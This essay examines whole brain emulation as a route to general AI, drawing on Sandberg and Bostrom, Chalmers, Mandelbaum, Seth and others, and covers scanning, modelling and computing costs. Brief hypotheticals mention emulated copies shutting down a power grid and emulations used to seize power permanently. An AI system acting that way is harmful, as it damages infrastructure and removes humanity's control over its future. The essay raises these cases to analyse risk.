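# Whole Brain Emulation as a Route to Artificial General Intelligence, and as a Way to Understand AI Risk

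## What a whole brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human or a mouse, and in 2026 researchers still disagree about whether anyone has built one of a fly. Most writers shorten the name to "emulation", but older articles and many titles use "upload" or "mind uploading".

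Suppose a structural engineer dies after thirty years of designing bridges. A laboratory preserves her brain, cuts it into extremely thin slices, photographs each slice under a microscope, and uses the pictures to work out which nerve cells were connected and how strongly. It then builds a program from this information and gives the program a camera and a voice. When shown a drawing of a footbridge, the program picks out the weak joint she would have picked out, and complains about it much as she would have. It remembers the name of her first dog, which she never wrote down. It can plan next week's work, and if it reads a new building code on Monday, it can apply the code on Tuesday. This ability to learn matters as much as the others, because a program that had all her memories but couldn't form new ones would soon be useless as an engineer.

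*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes emulation in roughly this way, and later researchers have kept its definitions. The report took the word "emulation" from computing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* illustrates the computing sense with the Commodore 64, an old home computer. An emulator of that machine runs its original programs unaltered because it reproduces the machine's instructions and their timing, without modelling the electricity in the chips. Brain emulation depends on a similar assumption, that at some level of detail between the single atom and the whole brain, a modeller can safely leave out anything finer.

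Sandberg and Bostrom also define emulation mathematically. A brain at time t has a state, x(t). A rule f takes that state and the current input I and gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. The model *simulates* the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models that have a quite different F but produce matching outputs through a clever choice of G.

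An emulation of a real brain would probably fail the strict version of this test, as Sandberg and Bostrom admit, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. They suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. By this standard, what the emulated engineer says on a given morning must be something the living one might have said, but it need not match her word for word.

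### What people confuse with it

Neuroscientists already run brain models with very large numbers of simulated neurons, some approaching the size of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the human-scale models as feasibility tests that rest on simplified biology. Where no complete wiring map exists, a modeller can fill in the connections by statistical rule, with the number per cell depending on the cell's type. The resulting network can resemble brains in general without reproducing any particular individual's brain.

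The 2008 roadmap ranks emulations by level of success. A model at a low level produces some activity typical of brains, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation, at a higher level, would show the full range of human behaviour and learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation, one level above that, would also keep most of the memories and skills of one person. The engineer belongs at this level. A species-generic emulation, if it worked, could presumably hold a job after some schooling, but the engineer's family and colleagues would not recognise it as the person they knew.

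A chatbot trained on someone's writings is a different case, because it is meant to imitate a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to a bottleneck: a diary contains far too little information to determine what was happening in the brain that produced it.

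Even a recording of a whole lifetime of sights, sounds and actions might not contain enough information to reconstruct a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it would hold less than 2 × 10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 connection strengths. That leaves at most about two bits per connection, some of which would be needed to specify which two neurons it joins. The argument seems sound to me, though limited.

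A record of behaviour cannot determine the brain that produced it, but an imitation based on that record need not be poor. For many everyday purposes, a good imitation of the engineer's emails might pass as her own.

Some AI is only loosely inspired by the brain. The artificial neural networks behind today's language models, named by analogy with neurons, consist of simplified units with adjustable connections. Developers set these connections by training the network on data, without using a map of a brain. They judge a maze-solving program by how efficiently it gets through the maze, regardless of how it works inside. But the Carboncopies Foundation insists that an emulation be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as the living animal's, not by how fast it finishes the maze.

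A partial emulation copies some of a brain's circuits or methods without reproducing a whole person. For example, a faithful model of one circuit in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, could not hold a conversation. It could still help people build other kinds of AI, and Sandberg and Bostrom list pattern recognition and AI among the uses for partial results.

### What an emulation would require

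Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities that whole brain emulation requires. Researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. They must also map the brain's structure after death, down to the individual connections. This map is called a connectome. Finally, they must run a model built from both kinds of data, with a real or virtual body that supplies its sensations and carries out its movements.

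The 2008 list had three steps: scan the brain, interpret the scan and simulate the result. Recording a living brain was not a separate step. It became one later because, as the later authors stress, nobody yet knows how to tell what a neuron does from a picture of its shape and connections. The model also needs what the roadmap calls update rules, which describe how neurons and their connections change from moment to moment and with experience. An emulation without these rules could not learn anything new.

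The word "whole" has no settled meaning. The full report by Zanichelli and colleagues sets the threshold at 90 per cent of a brain's neurons, while their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets it at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

### Intelligence, alignment and catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. "Software AGI" here means AGI that people make by programming or training, without copying a particular brain. An emulation is also software, but its abilities would come from the brain it copies rather than from programmers and training data.

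A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It could think as a person does but faster, finishing a year of design work in a day. It could be a collective, such as ten thousand copies of one engineer dividing up a project that no existing firm could finish. Or it could think better, understanding things that no number of human engineers would understand, however long they worked on the problem.

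Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what the people affected by it want or need. A system can be capable without being aligned, just as a talented person can be a swindler. "Catastrophe" covers both human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. If a small group used emulations to seize power and never gave it up, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

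### How the idea developed

The idea is older than the computers it depends on. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people gradually replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, without a break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the inhabitants' minds and makes new bodies for them. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) described in technical terms, for a popular audience, how software could take over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

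Sandberg and Bostrom consider Ralph Merkle's 1989 technical report the first careful analysis of brain emulation. Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the cell-to-cell wiring of something as large as a human brain was only a few decades off. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring was about a cubic millimetre.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted the proposals by whether the original brain is destroyed during scanning, replaced gradually, or left intact. The engineer's case involves destructive uploading, which many expect to become feasible first. Chalmers was mainly interested in whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, which are separate questions from what it could do.

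Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, considered the social consequences of brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers might then become powerful enough to run a brain emulation before anyone knew how to design an intelligent program. Neuroscientists who understood only the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, could still copy the whole, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works. Hanson expected uploads to be cheap to copy, leading to a population explosion among them, falling wages, and a return of Darwinian selection on human values.

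Hanson also thought this future was unusually easy to see clearly. His claim was about forecasting an economy, and he did not argue in the article for the later idea that emulations help people see why AI might be dangerous.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. According to the roadmap, emulation had one advantage over AI as a research goal, because people could at least say how far away it was. The roadmap also listed AI among the technologies that might arrive before emulation. The 2025 report updated the technical picture and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Both documents leave social and ethical questions aside, so neither helps much in assessing the danger.

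In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that his company had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Carboncopies Foundation replied that a model without an individual's memories or connection strengths is a generic model, not an upload. That September, after a series of viral videos of virtual flies playing video games, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that still nobody had uploaded a fly. Under the definition used here, the critics are right that the fly was not uploaded, whatever the merits of the work.

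### Three claims about emulation

The first claim is that emulation is a route to AGI. This means that a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain would have a human's general intelligence, and that somebody could make such a copy in practice. A person can accept the first part and think the second is hopeless.

The second claim is that emulation makes AI risk easier to understand. Many people find it hard to picture abstract software being dangerous. They may find it easier to picture the engineer running a thousand times faster than her old colleagues, with as many copies of her as somebody will pay for. Using an imagined person this way (the emulation comparison) could help even if no one ever builds an emulation. It could also mislead people if AI made by training differs from the engineer in ways that affect the risk.

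The third claim is that an emulation's human values would not make it safe. Many people in the field hope they would. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some expect brain-like AI to make alignment easier, and Andregg, who has a company to promote, promises an upload that is "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions." But those values belong to the person who was scanned, and alignment also concerns everyone else who would have to live with the result.

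## Why a faithful emulation would be a general intelligence

The argument from brains to AGI has four premises:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They produce it by physical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce those processes closely enough.
4. A machine that reproduced them would behave as intelligently as the person whose brain it copied.

If all four are true, a faithful emulation of the bridge engineer would be an AGI. Like her, it couldn't practise medicine or translate Persian at first. But she could learn to do either given enough time, and so could a copy with working update rules.

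Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes a similar argument. His premises are that "the human brain is a machine", that people will be able to emulate this machine "before long", and that if they do emulate it, "there will be AI". He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". By a machine he means a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and he thinks every organ in the body is a machine in this sense. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is something like a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest that would stop people from emulating the brain even though they could.

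Chalmers's premise about capacity is partly a forecast. It combines two claims, that a computer could reproduce a brain and that people will manage it within a few centuries, and a reader might accept only the first. The numbered version above leaves the forecast out. Chalmers also defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Given that definition, it is hardly surprising that an emulation would behave intelligently, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone could build one.

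### Brains, bodies and physics

Several critics have objected that intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in a culture, and that a copied brain would have neither. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that builders could give the system a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computation. Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher who is sceptical about emulation, agrees that the objection can be met. In *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), he calls the body a small roadblock at most, since anyone who could copy a whole brain would find artificial senses and limbs much easier to make.

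Hormones complicate this answer because they change how the brain works. The adrenal glands and sex organs produce steroids that no wiring diagram of the brain shows, and Mandelbaum cites research linking testosterone and cortisol to aggression. A model of the engineer that left them out might have her memories but a different temper. The modeller therefore has to include the hormones, or at least their effects, which adds work but doesn't seem to raise a new difficulty in principle.

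Fewer people reject the claim that brains work by physical processes. Those who do are mainly Cartesian dualists, who believe that a nonphysical mind intervenes in what the brain does. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist, who thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. But he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects the brain in a way that nobody could emulate, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. So a person can accept this premise without being a materialist about consciousness.

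### Could a computer do what the brain does?

Chalmers argues that if computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, then simulating all the microphysics in a brain would reproduce whatever the brain does.

Some philosophers and scientists deny that any computer could match human intelligence. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. His objection does little to weaken the case for emulation, because a modeller can copy neurons without assuming that the brain follows such rules.

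Penrose raises a more serious objection. Chalmers replies that if the brain does exploit special quantum processes, people could build an artificial system that exploits them too. This reply supports his limited conclusion that there will be AI of some sort, but it gives much less support to the case for emulation. A device that depended on exotic physics would not be a program for an ordinary computer, and nobody could assume that it would be easy to copy or speed up, which are the properties that make emulations worth worrying about. The risk argument therefore requires Penrose to be wrong. Chalmers thinks he is, and sees little reason to believe that human thought exceeds what ordinary computers can compute.

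The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a more modest doubt in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Digital computers cannot exactly reproduce processes that vary continuously, involve real randomness or are sensitive to arbitrarily small differences in their starting conditions. Seth suggests that brains may depend on some processes of this sort, such as electromagnetic fields, fine differences in timing and chemicals that diffuse freely through tissue. Scientists routinely use computers to approximate such processes, but the approximations are generally inexact.

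An approximation is probably enough for intelligent behaviour. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Chalmers requires only that the copy's errors stay within something like the brain's background noise. An engineer can design sound bridges even though her own neurons are noisy. Seth argues mainly against machine consciousness, where it is harder to know how much error would matter.

### How much detail is enough

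The argument that a simulation of every particle would work matters little in practice if nobody could run one. Emulation therefore depends on some coarser level of detail being good enough. Mandelbaum argues that the most convenient candidate, the connectome, leaves out too much.

His best evidence concerns neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. They can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, and can activate or silence an entire circuit. In one small worm, they act on every neuron and connection. Similarly, a sedative can put the engineer to sleep within minutes, probably without altering her connectome, so two brains with the same wiring can be in very different states of mind.

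Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face an unattractive choice. They can accept that some of the mind depends on biological material, in which case software won't reproduce that part. Or they can say that the mind depends on how its parts function, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons, perhaps far smaller. This second position, which he calls "subneural functionalism", allows emulation in principle, but people have to measure and understand more first if the necessary detail is finer. He thinks the project is hopeless even in the medium to long term if it requires copying the brain molecule for molecule.

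Mandelbaum has refuted the view that a wiring diagram is enough for emulation, but the 2008 roadmap did not depend on that view. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the roadmap covered eleven levels of resolution, from a single equation for a whole population of neurons down to tracking individual molecules. Robin Hanson objects in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that every discussion of emulation he has seen in over three decades addresses how much structure inside the neuron a model must include, and that most people expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient.

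Hanson's reply doesn't resolve his worry about cost, and Seth gives a reason to take it seriously. Engineers can build bridges without knowing quantum mechanics because the behaviour of girders doesn't depend on the details of the particles inside them. Physicists call this a separation of scales. People designed computers to have it so that software runs the same on different machines, but nothing required evolution to keep the levels of a brain separate. For instance, some of neurons' electrical spikes appear to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A modeller who treated every spike purely as a signal would miss part of why such spikes occur.

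Small omissions could also affect how clever the copy is. Linssen and Koene describe a common variation in a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. Researchers have associated this variation with better working memory. Geneticists have linked hundreds of other locations in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. A model of an engineer's brain that ignored the chemistry behind such effects might still design bridges, but less well than the engineer did.

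None of this shows that a suitable level doesn't exist. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected to Chalmers that neurons constantly adapt, so a model would have to include the biochemistry that lets them do so. Chalmers accepts the point and calls the extra detail a difference in degree. That seems right in principle, but enough extra detail can make a project impractical. According to Seth, researchers have recently developed measures of how far a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without its fine detail. Applied to brains, these measures might eventually let researchers test whether a suitable level exists.

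### Possible, practical and first

Linssen and Koene both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation. They see "no fundamental reason" why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original. But they note that each mechanism added to a model requires more measurements, storage and computing power, and that halving a simulation's time step to make it more accurate typically doubles the computation. They assume practical feasibility in order to discuss what would follow from it, so their article is not evidence that emulation is feasible.

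Chalmers has offered a rough timetable, which he says is not science. He expects people to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for bodies and environments, so a human emulation might arrive around 2300. The estimate is deliberately conservative, but it shows that his argument implies little about what will happen within the lifetimes of people now alive.

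Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the argument doesn't tell us how people will first achieve AI. He thought direct programming was unlikely to succeed, but he didn't rule out emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning. Since then, machine learning has produced the language models that people use every day, while emulation has produced nothing comparable.

Mandelbaum goes further in his abstract and claims that emulation is "at best, no more compelling" than other far-flung routes to superintelligence. Hanson fairly complains that the paper never examines the other routes, since a comparison needs evidence about both sides. But Mandelbaum does show that nobody can say how far away emulation is without knowing which details matter, and this weakens the main advantage that Sandberg and Bostrom claimed for it.

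### A copy that passes every test

Suppose somebody succeeds anyway and builds a silicon copy of the engineer that passes every test anyone can devise. It finds the weak joint in the drawing and remembers the dog, and her sister talks to it on the phone for an hour without noticing anything odd. People may still ask whether it acts intelligently, whether it is conscious and whether it is her, and these questions can have different answers.

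A faithful emulation acts intelligently, because the tests measured intelligent behaviour. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could duplicate a person's behaviour without having a mind or any real understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence only by what a system does and is disposed to do. Seth, who doubts that digital computers can be conscious, also defines intelligence by what a system can do.

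If an emulation correctly calculates the load on a bridge, engineers can use the result to build the bridge. Intelligent work is in this respect like computing, and Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer. He grants that the common objection, that a simulation of a thing is not the thing, holds for a rainstorm, since a simulated one isn't wet.

The argument that emulations could be dangerous does not require them to be conscious. If ten thousand copies of an emulated engineer shut down a country's power grid, the country would lose power whether or not the copies felt anything. Chalmers makes the same point about superintelligent systems in general, which he says would transform the world even if they were not "truly conscious or intelligent".

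Mandelbaum argues that consciousness may matter after all, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If a copy had no feelings, it might have no desires, and a system without desires would not do anything on its own. It might not even have beliefs, if having beliefs requires having desires. A billion such copies would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

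Hanson replies that an emulation by definition has the same inputs and outputs as the original brain. Employers have never known whether their staff's motivations are real or fake, and have managed anyway. A commenter on his post, a former doctoral student who had taken a class with Mandelbaum, objects that this misses the point. The commenter thinks Mandelbaum means a copy of the connectome alone, which would behave differently from the original. For example, the copy might be sluggish where the original person was energetic.

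Both can be right, because they have different machines in mind. A copy that left out the chemistry of mood might well do nothing, but it would then fail the tests, so it would not be a faithful emulation. A copy that included everything affecting the engineer's behaviour would do her work, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum's argument applies to this second copy only if feelings affect behaviour in a way that no computation can reproduce, and he gives no separate argument for that.

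### Would it be conscious?

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. Whether the copy is conscious matters a great deal morally. If it can suffer, then deleting it, or making it check drawings for a subjective century, could be a terrible wrong, and this would limit what people may do to keep emulations under control.

To argue that a good enough copy would be conscious, Chalmers imagines a gradual change. Surgeons replace one of the engineer's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They do the same with her other neurons, and with any other parts of the brain that matter, until no biological brain is left. Since each part does what its predecessor did, she behaves the same throughout and says she is conscious if asked.

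If her experience vanished suddenly along the way, replacing one tiny part would have switched her from full consciousness to none. If that part were made of smaller pieces, the surgeons could replace those one at a time, and if her experience still vanished suddenly, replacing a single piece would have ended it. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that such a small change could have such a large effect.

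Her consciousness might instead fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or no longer experience sound at all, while still describing the colours of a sunset and humming along to the radio. She would be sincere but completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers also finds this hard to believe, and concludes that her consciousness most likely stays as it was. If so, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are organised, not on what they are made of.

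Seth reports two good objections. Block says that the argument begs the question. If consciousness does depend on biological material, the engineer's experience would change during the operation, but she might not notice, because experience can change without the person being aware of the change. The argument relies on our finding it incredible that she wouldn't notice, and someone already convinced that biology matters may find it merely strange.

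The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that the operation is possible. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. If the parts can't do what neurons do, her behaviour will change, and the puzzle about unchanged behaviour never arises. Seth adds that imagining the impossible tells us little about the actual world. This objection is strong against fitting silicon parts into living tissue, but weaker against a complete software model, in which nitric oxide is one more quantity to calculate. The main problem for such a model is the amount of computation required.

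Some evidence supports the biological view that only living things, or things very like them, can be conscious. In a well-known experiment, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Mandelbaum explains that Block infers from this that people consciously see all twelve letters but can report only a few. If so, this would count against the global workspace theory, which holds that for information to be conscious is for it to be available to processes such as reasoning and speech. But it would not show that neurons are necessary, since some other kind of processing might account for the unreported letters. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory has not been ruled out.

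Other philosophers are less convinced by it. Johannes Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of the view in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither "entirely compelling". Chalmers points out that nobody understands how neurons could produce experience either, so not understanding how silicon could do it is no special reason for doubt. His side has the stronger case, but it isn't strong enough to settle whether the copy would have feelings.

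### Would it be her?

Consciousness wouldn't make the copy the same person as the engineer. A molecule-for-molecule twin of the engineer would be conscious but still be somebody else. Chalmers gives one argument for and one against the copy being the same person.

Suppose that the scan had left her unharmed. She goes home, and the copy wakes up in the laboratory believing that her house is its own. Most people would say that she, not the copy, is the engineer. But then it is hard to see how killing her during the scan could have turned the copy into her.

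Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of her brain each month for a hundred months. It seems absurd that she would die in any particular month. If she is the same person after each step, she is the same person at the end. And if she can survive the process over a hundred months, it is hard to say why she couldn't survive it over an hour, a second or no time at all, which would be destructive uploading.

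The arguments can't both be sound. Someone who thinks uploading is survival can say that she would continue as two people, as she might if surgeons put the halves of her brain into different bodies. Someone who thinks it is death can say that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship that gets new planks over the years remains the same ship, while a replica built from scratch does not.

Whether the copy would be the same person as the original would matter to anyone deciding whether to be scanned, and to courts deciding who owned the original's property, but it would not change what the copy could do. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers on the related case of a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them elsewhere from new matter. In the survey, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies.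 Chalmers leans towards survival for uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind.

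## How a brain would be scanned and run, and how far the work has got

To make a copy of the engineer, a laboratory would have to preserve her brain, slice or expand it, photograph it, trace its neurons, work out how each cell and connection behaves, run the result on a computer, give it a body and check that it works. Neuroscientists have done each step for some small animal or small piece of tissue, but nobody has yet done all of them well for a single brain.

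### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place. The later steps destroy the tissue, so if the laboratory doesn't record a protein and discovers ten years later that it mattered, the information can't be recovered.

The next step is imaging. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and many of the structures that matter are ten or twenty times smaller. Electron microscopes can resolve them. Technicians cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (millions of them for a human brain) and photograph each one at about 10 nanometres per pixel. The grey images show the shapes of cells very clearly but, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, contain little information about which chemical messengers a neuron uses or which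 receptors sit at a connection.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue by up to about twenty times in each direction. A light microscope can then pick out details that were originally about 20 nanometres across. Technicians can also stain the expanded tissue with dyes that mark particular proteins, so the pictures show some of the tissue's chemistry as well as its structure. But a twentyfold expansion in each direction increases the volume 8,000-fold, so the engineer's brain, at a little over a litre, would swell to roughly 10,000 litres. A laboratory would have to expand it in small blocks and match up the edges afterwards.

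In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Max Schons, the physician who led the project behind the 2025 report, cites this estimate in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. A human brain has at least 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging one at the same speed would take more than 200,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the resulting images would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

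Software then follows each neuron from picture to picture. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two different neurons together, and people have to find and correct these errors. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. The Wellcome Trust expected proofreading to cost $7–21 billion for one mouse brain, far more than the imaging. By the time of the 2025 report, researchers had identified about 16,000 cells in the cubic millimetre of human cortex they had imaged, and had fully proofread 104 neurons.

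Better tools have greatly changed these estimates. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, learned what real neurons look like from thousands of checked reconstructions, and rejects joins that look wrong. Schons says it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinctive colour. Schons thinks these tools, combined with expansion microscopy, could produce a first mouse wiring diagram in about five years. He puts the cost at $100 million in one passage and in the low hundreds of millions in another.

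A human wiring diagram is a long way off. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, one cubic millimetre would take nearly 15,000 hours, and a human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm diagram, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent for a human diagram to cost a billion dollars. Schons estimates that the first human brain would cost about $100 billion, scaling up from the mouse at current equipment prices.

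### From wiring diagram to working model

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a program also needs to know what each neuron does with the signals it receives. The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one main equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, I is the current arriving from other cells and R is the membrane's resistance. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike. The program then resets V and sends the spike to every cell downstream, scaled by the strength of each connection.

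More detailed models use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which also track the channels that let charged particles through the membrane. A modeller can divide such a neuron into several compartments, because a signal arriving at the tip of a branch has a different effect from one arriving near the cell body. According to Schons, even a simple neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can have millions.

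The best way to set these numbers is to record the neurons of a living animal and then scan the same animal's brain. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed simple tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished wiring diagram in 2026.

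No current method can record the activity of every neuron in a human brain. Electrodes typically record up to about a thousand neurons at a time, and they damage the tissue they pass through. Optical methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but they reach only a small area and require neurons genetically altered to glow. Sampling a million neurons 20 times a second produces 20 million data points a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording of a human brain would need about 17 trillion a second.

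Modellers would therefore have to infer most of what her neurons did from their structure and chemistry. There is some evidence that this can work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a connection reliably predicted its strength. They propose to learn such relationships in animals small enough to measure completely, and then apply them to larger brains. Schons considers the approach promising but speculative. The approach also assumes that relationships found in fish and flies hold in people, which nobody can check without the human recordings that the method is supposed to replace.

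### Why learning is harder to copy than signalling

Physiologists understand fast signalling fairly well because they can test it. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so an experimenter can put an electrode into a cell, inject a current, record the response and repeat this hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The update rules are much harder to observe. A connection may become stronger for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes, for several hours after a lesson, or for years. Over days and weeks, new connections form and old ones disappear. Lasting changes depend on cells switching genes on and building proteins, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect them. To work out the rules, an experimenter would want to examine the same connections before and after learning, and to know what happened to them in between. But the methods that show connections in full detail destroy the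 tissue, so each brain can be examined this way only once. Recordings from living brains last minutes or hours and cover only a few of the hundreds of chemical signals involved.

Modellers have learning rules to try. In one popular rule, a connection strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. Experimenters have seen this in the laboratory under particular patterns of stimulation. Nobody knows whether this rule, or any short list of rules, describes how the brain changes when an engineer learns a new building code.

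A model with fixed connections could run the engineer's brain as it was at the moment of preservation. It might have her old skills and memories, and it could keep a thought going for as long as the activity in its circuits lasted. But it would not remember the new building code the next day, and practice would not improve its drawing. Today's language models also mostly work with fixed connections, and they get around this limitation by rereading long records of what has happened so far. The emulated engineer could read notes too, but only at the pace and with the short attention span of a human reader. She might still be useful for short jobs, but she would not be an AGI as defined here, because she couldn't learn a new profession.

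Modellers could also include update rules that were slightly wrong, and the copy's personality might then change over time.

The requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" in the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues cover neurons, connections, cell types and speed, but not learning. Somebody could therefore meet the published minimum and announce the first emulation of a fly, even if the emulated fly could not learn. But Schons, who worked on the same report, says in his essay that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring.

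### What it would take to run

The 2025 report estimates the computing needs of two reference models. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and lets connections weaken and recover over short periods. Neither includes lasting changes to connections, and Zanichelli and colleagues say such emulations could not form new memories. Their later summary gives about 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain, and 5–10 × 10^15 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain.

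Most of this comes from the connections, as a rough calculation shows. A human brain has at least 10^14 of them. A program that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond has to update each one 10,000 times per second, for a total of 10^18 updates per second. At around ten operations per update, that makes 10^19 operations per second. The connections also explain the memory estimate, since 1 to 3 petabytes allows 10 to 30 bytes for each one, enough to store a few numbers.

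In theory, the Colossus cluster that the AI company xAI built could already, in its original form, do ten times as many operations per second as an emulation would need. Memory and communication between processors are more difficult. Holding the 1 to 3 petabytes an emulation needs would take 12,500 to 37,500 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Schons gives a figure of 20,000. Each processor would then have to keep sending out updates on which of its neurons have fired. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold over the same period.

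Researchers at Fudan University in China ran into this problem in 2024, when they simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because processors were waiting for data from one another. The model was also heavily simplified. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run showed only that computers can handle a network of roughly this size.

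Engineers may find methods that need less computation. An event-driven program updates a connection only when a spike arrives, which saves work because most connections are idle most of the time. The computational neuroscientist Aimone reports in slides that small wiring diagrams run 100 times faster on neuromorphic chips, which are designed to work more like networks of neurons. Such improvements would also determine how fast and cheaply emulations could run, which matters for whether they could become superintelligent.

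But the computing and storage needed could also be far higher. If a faithful model needs hundreds of compartments per neuron rather than five, both rise in proportion. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much detail turned out to matter. The 2025 figures look much more precise because they are based on an assumed level of detail.
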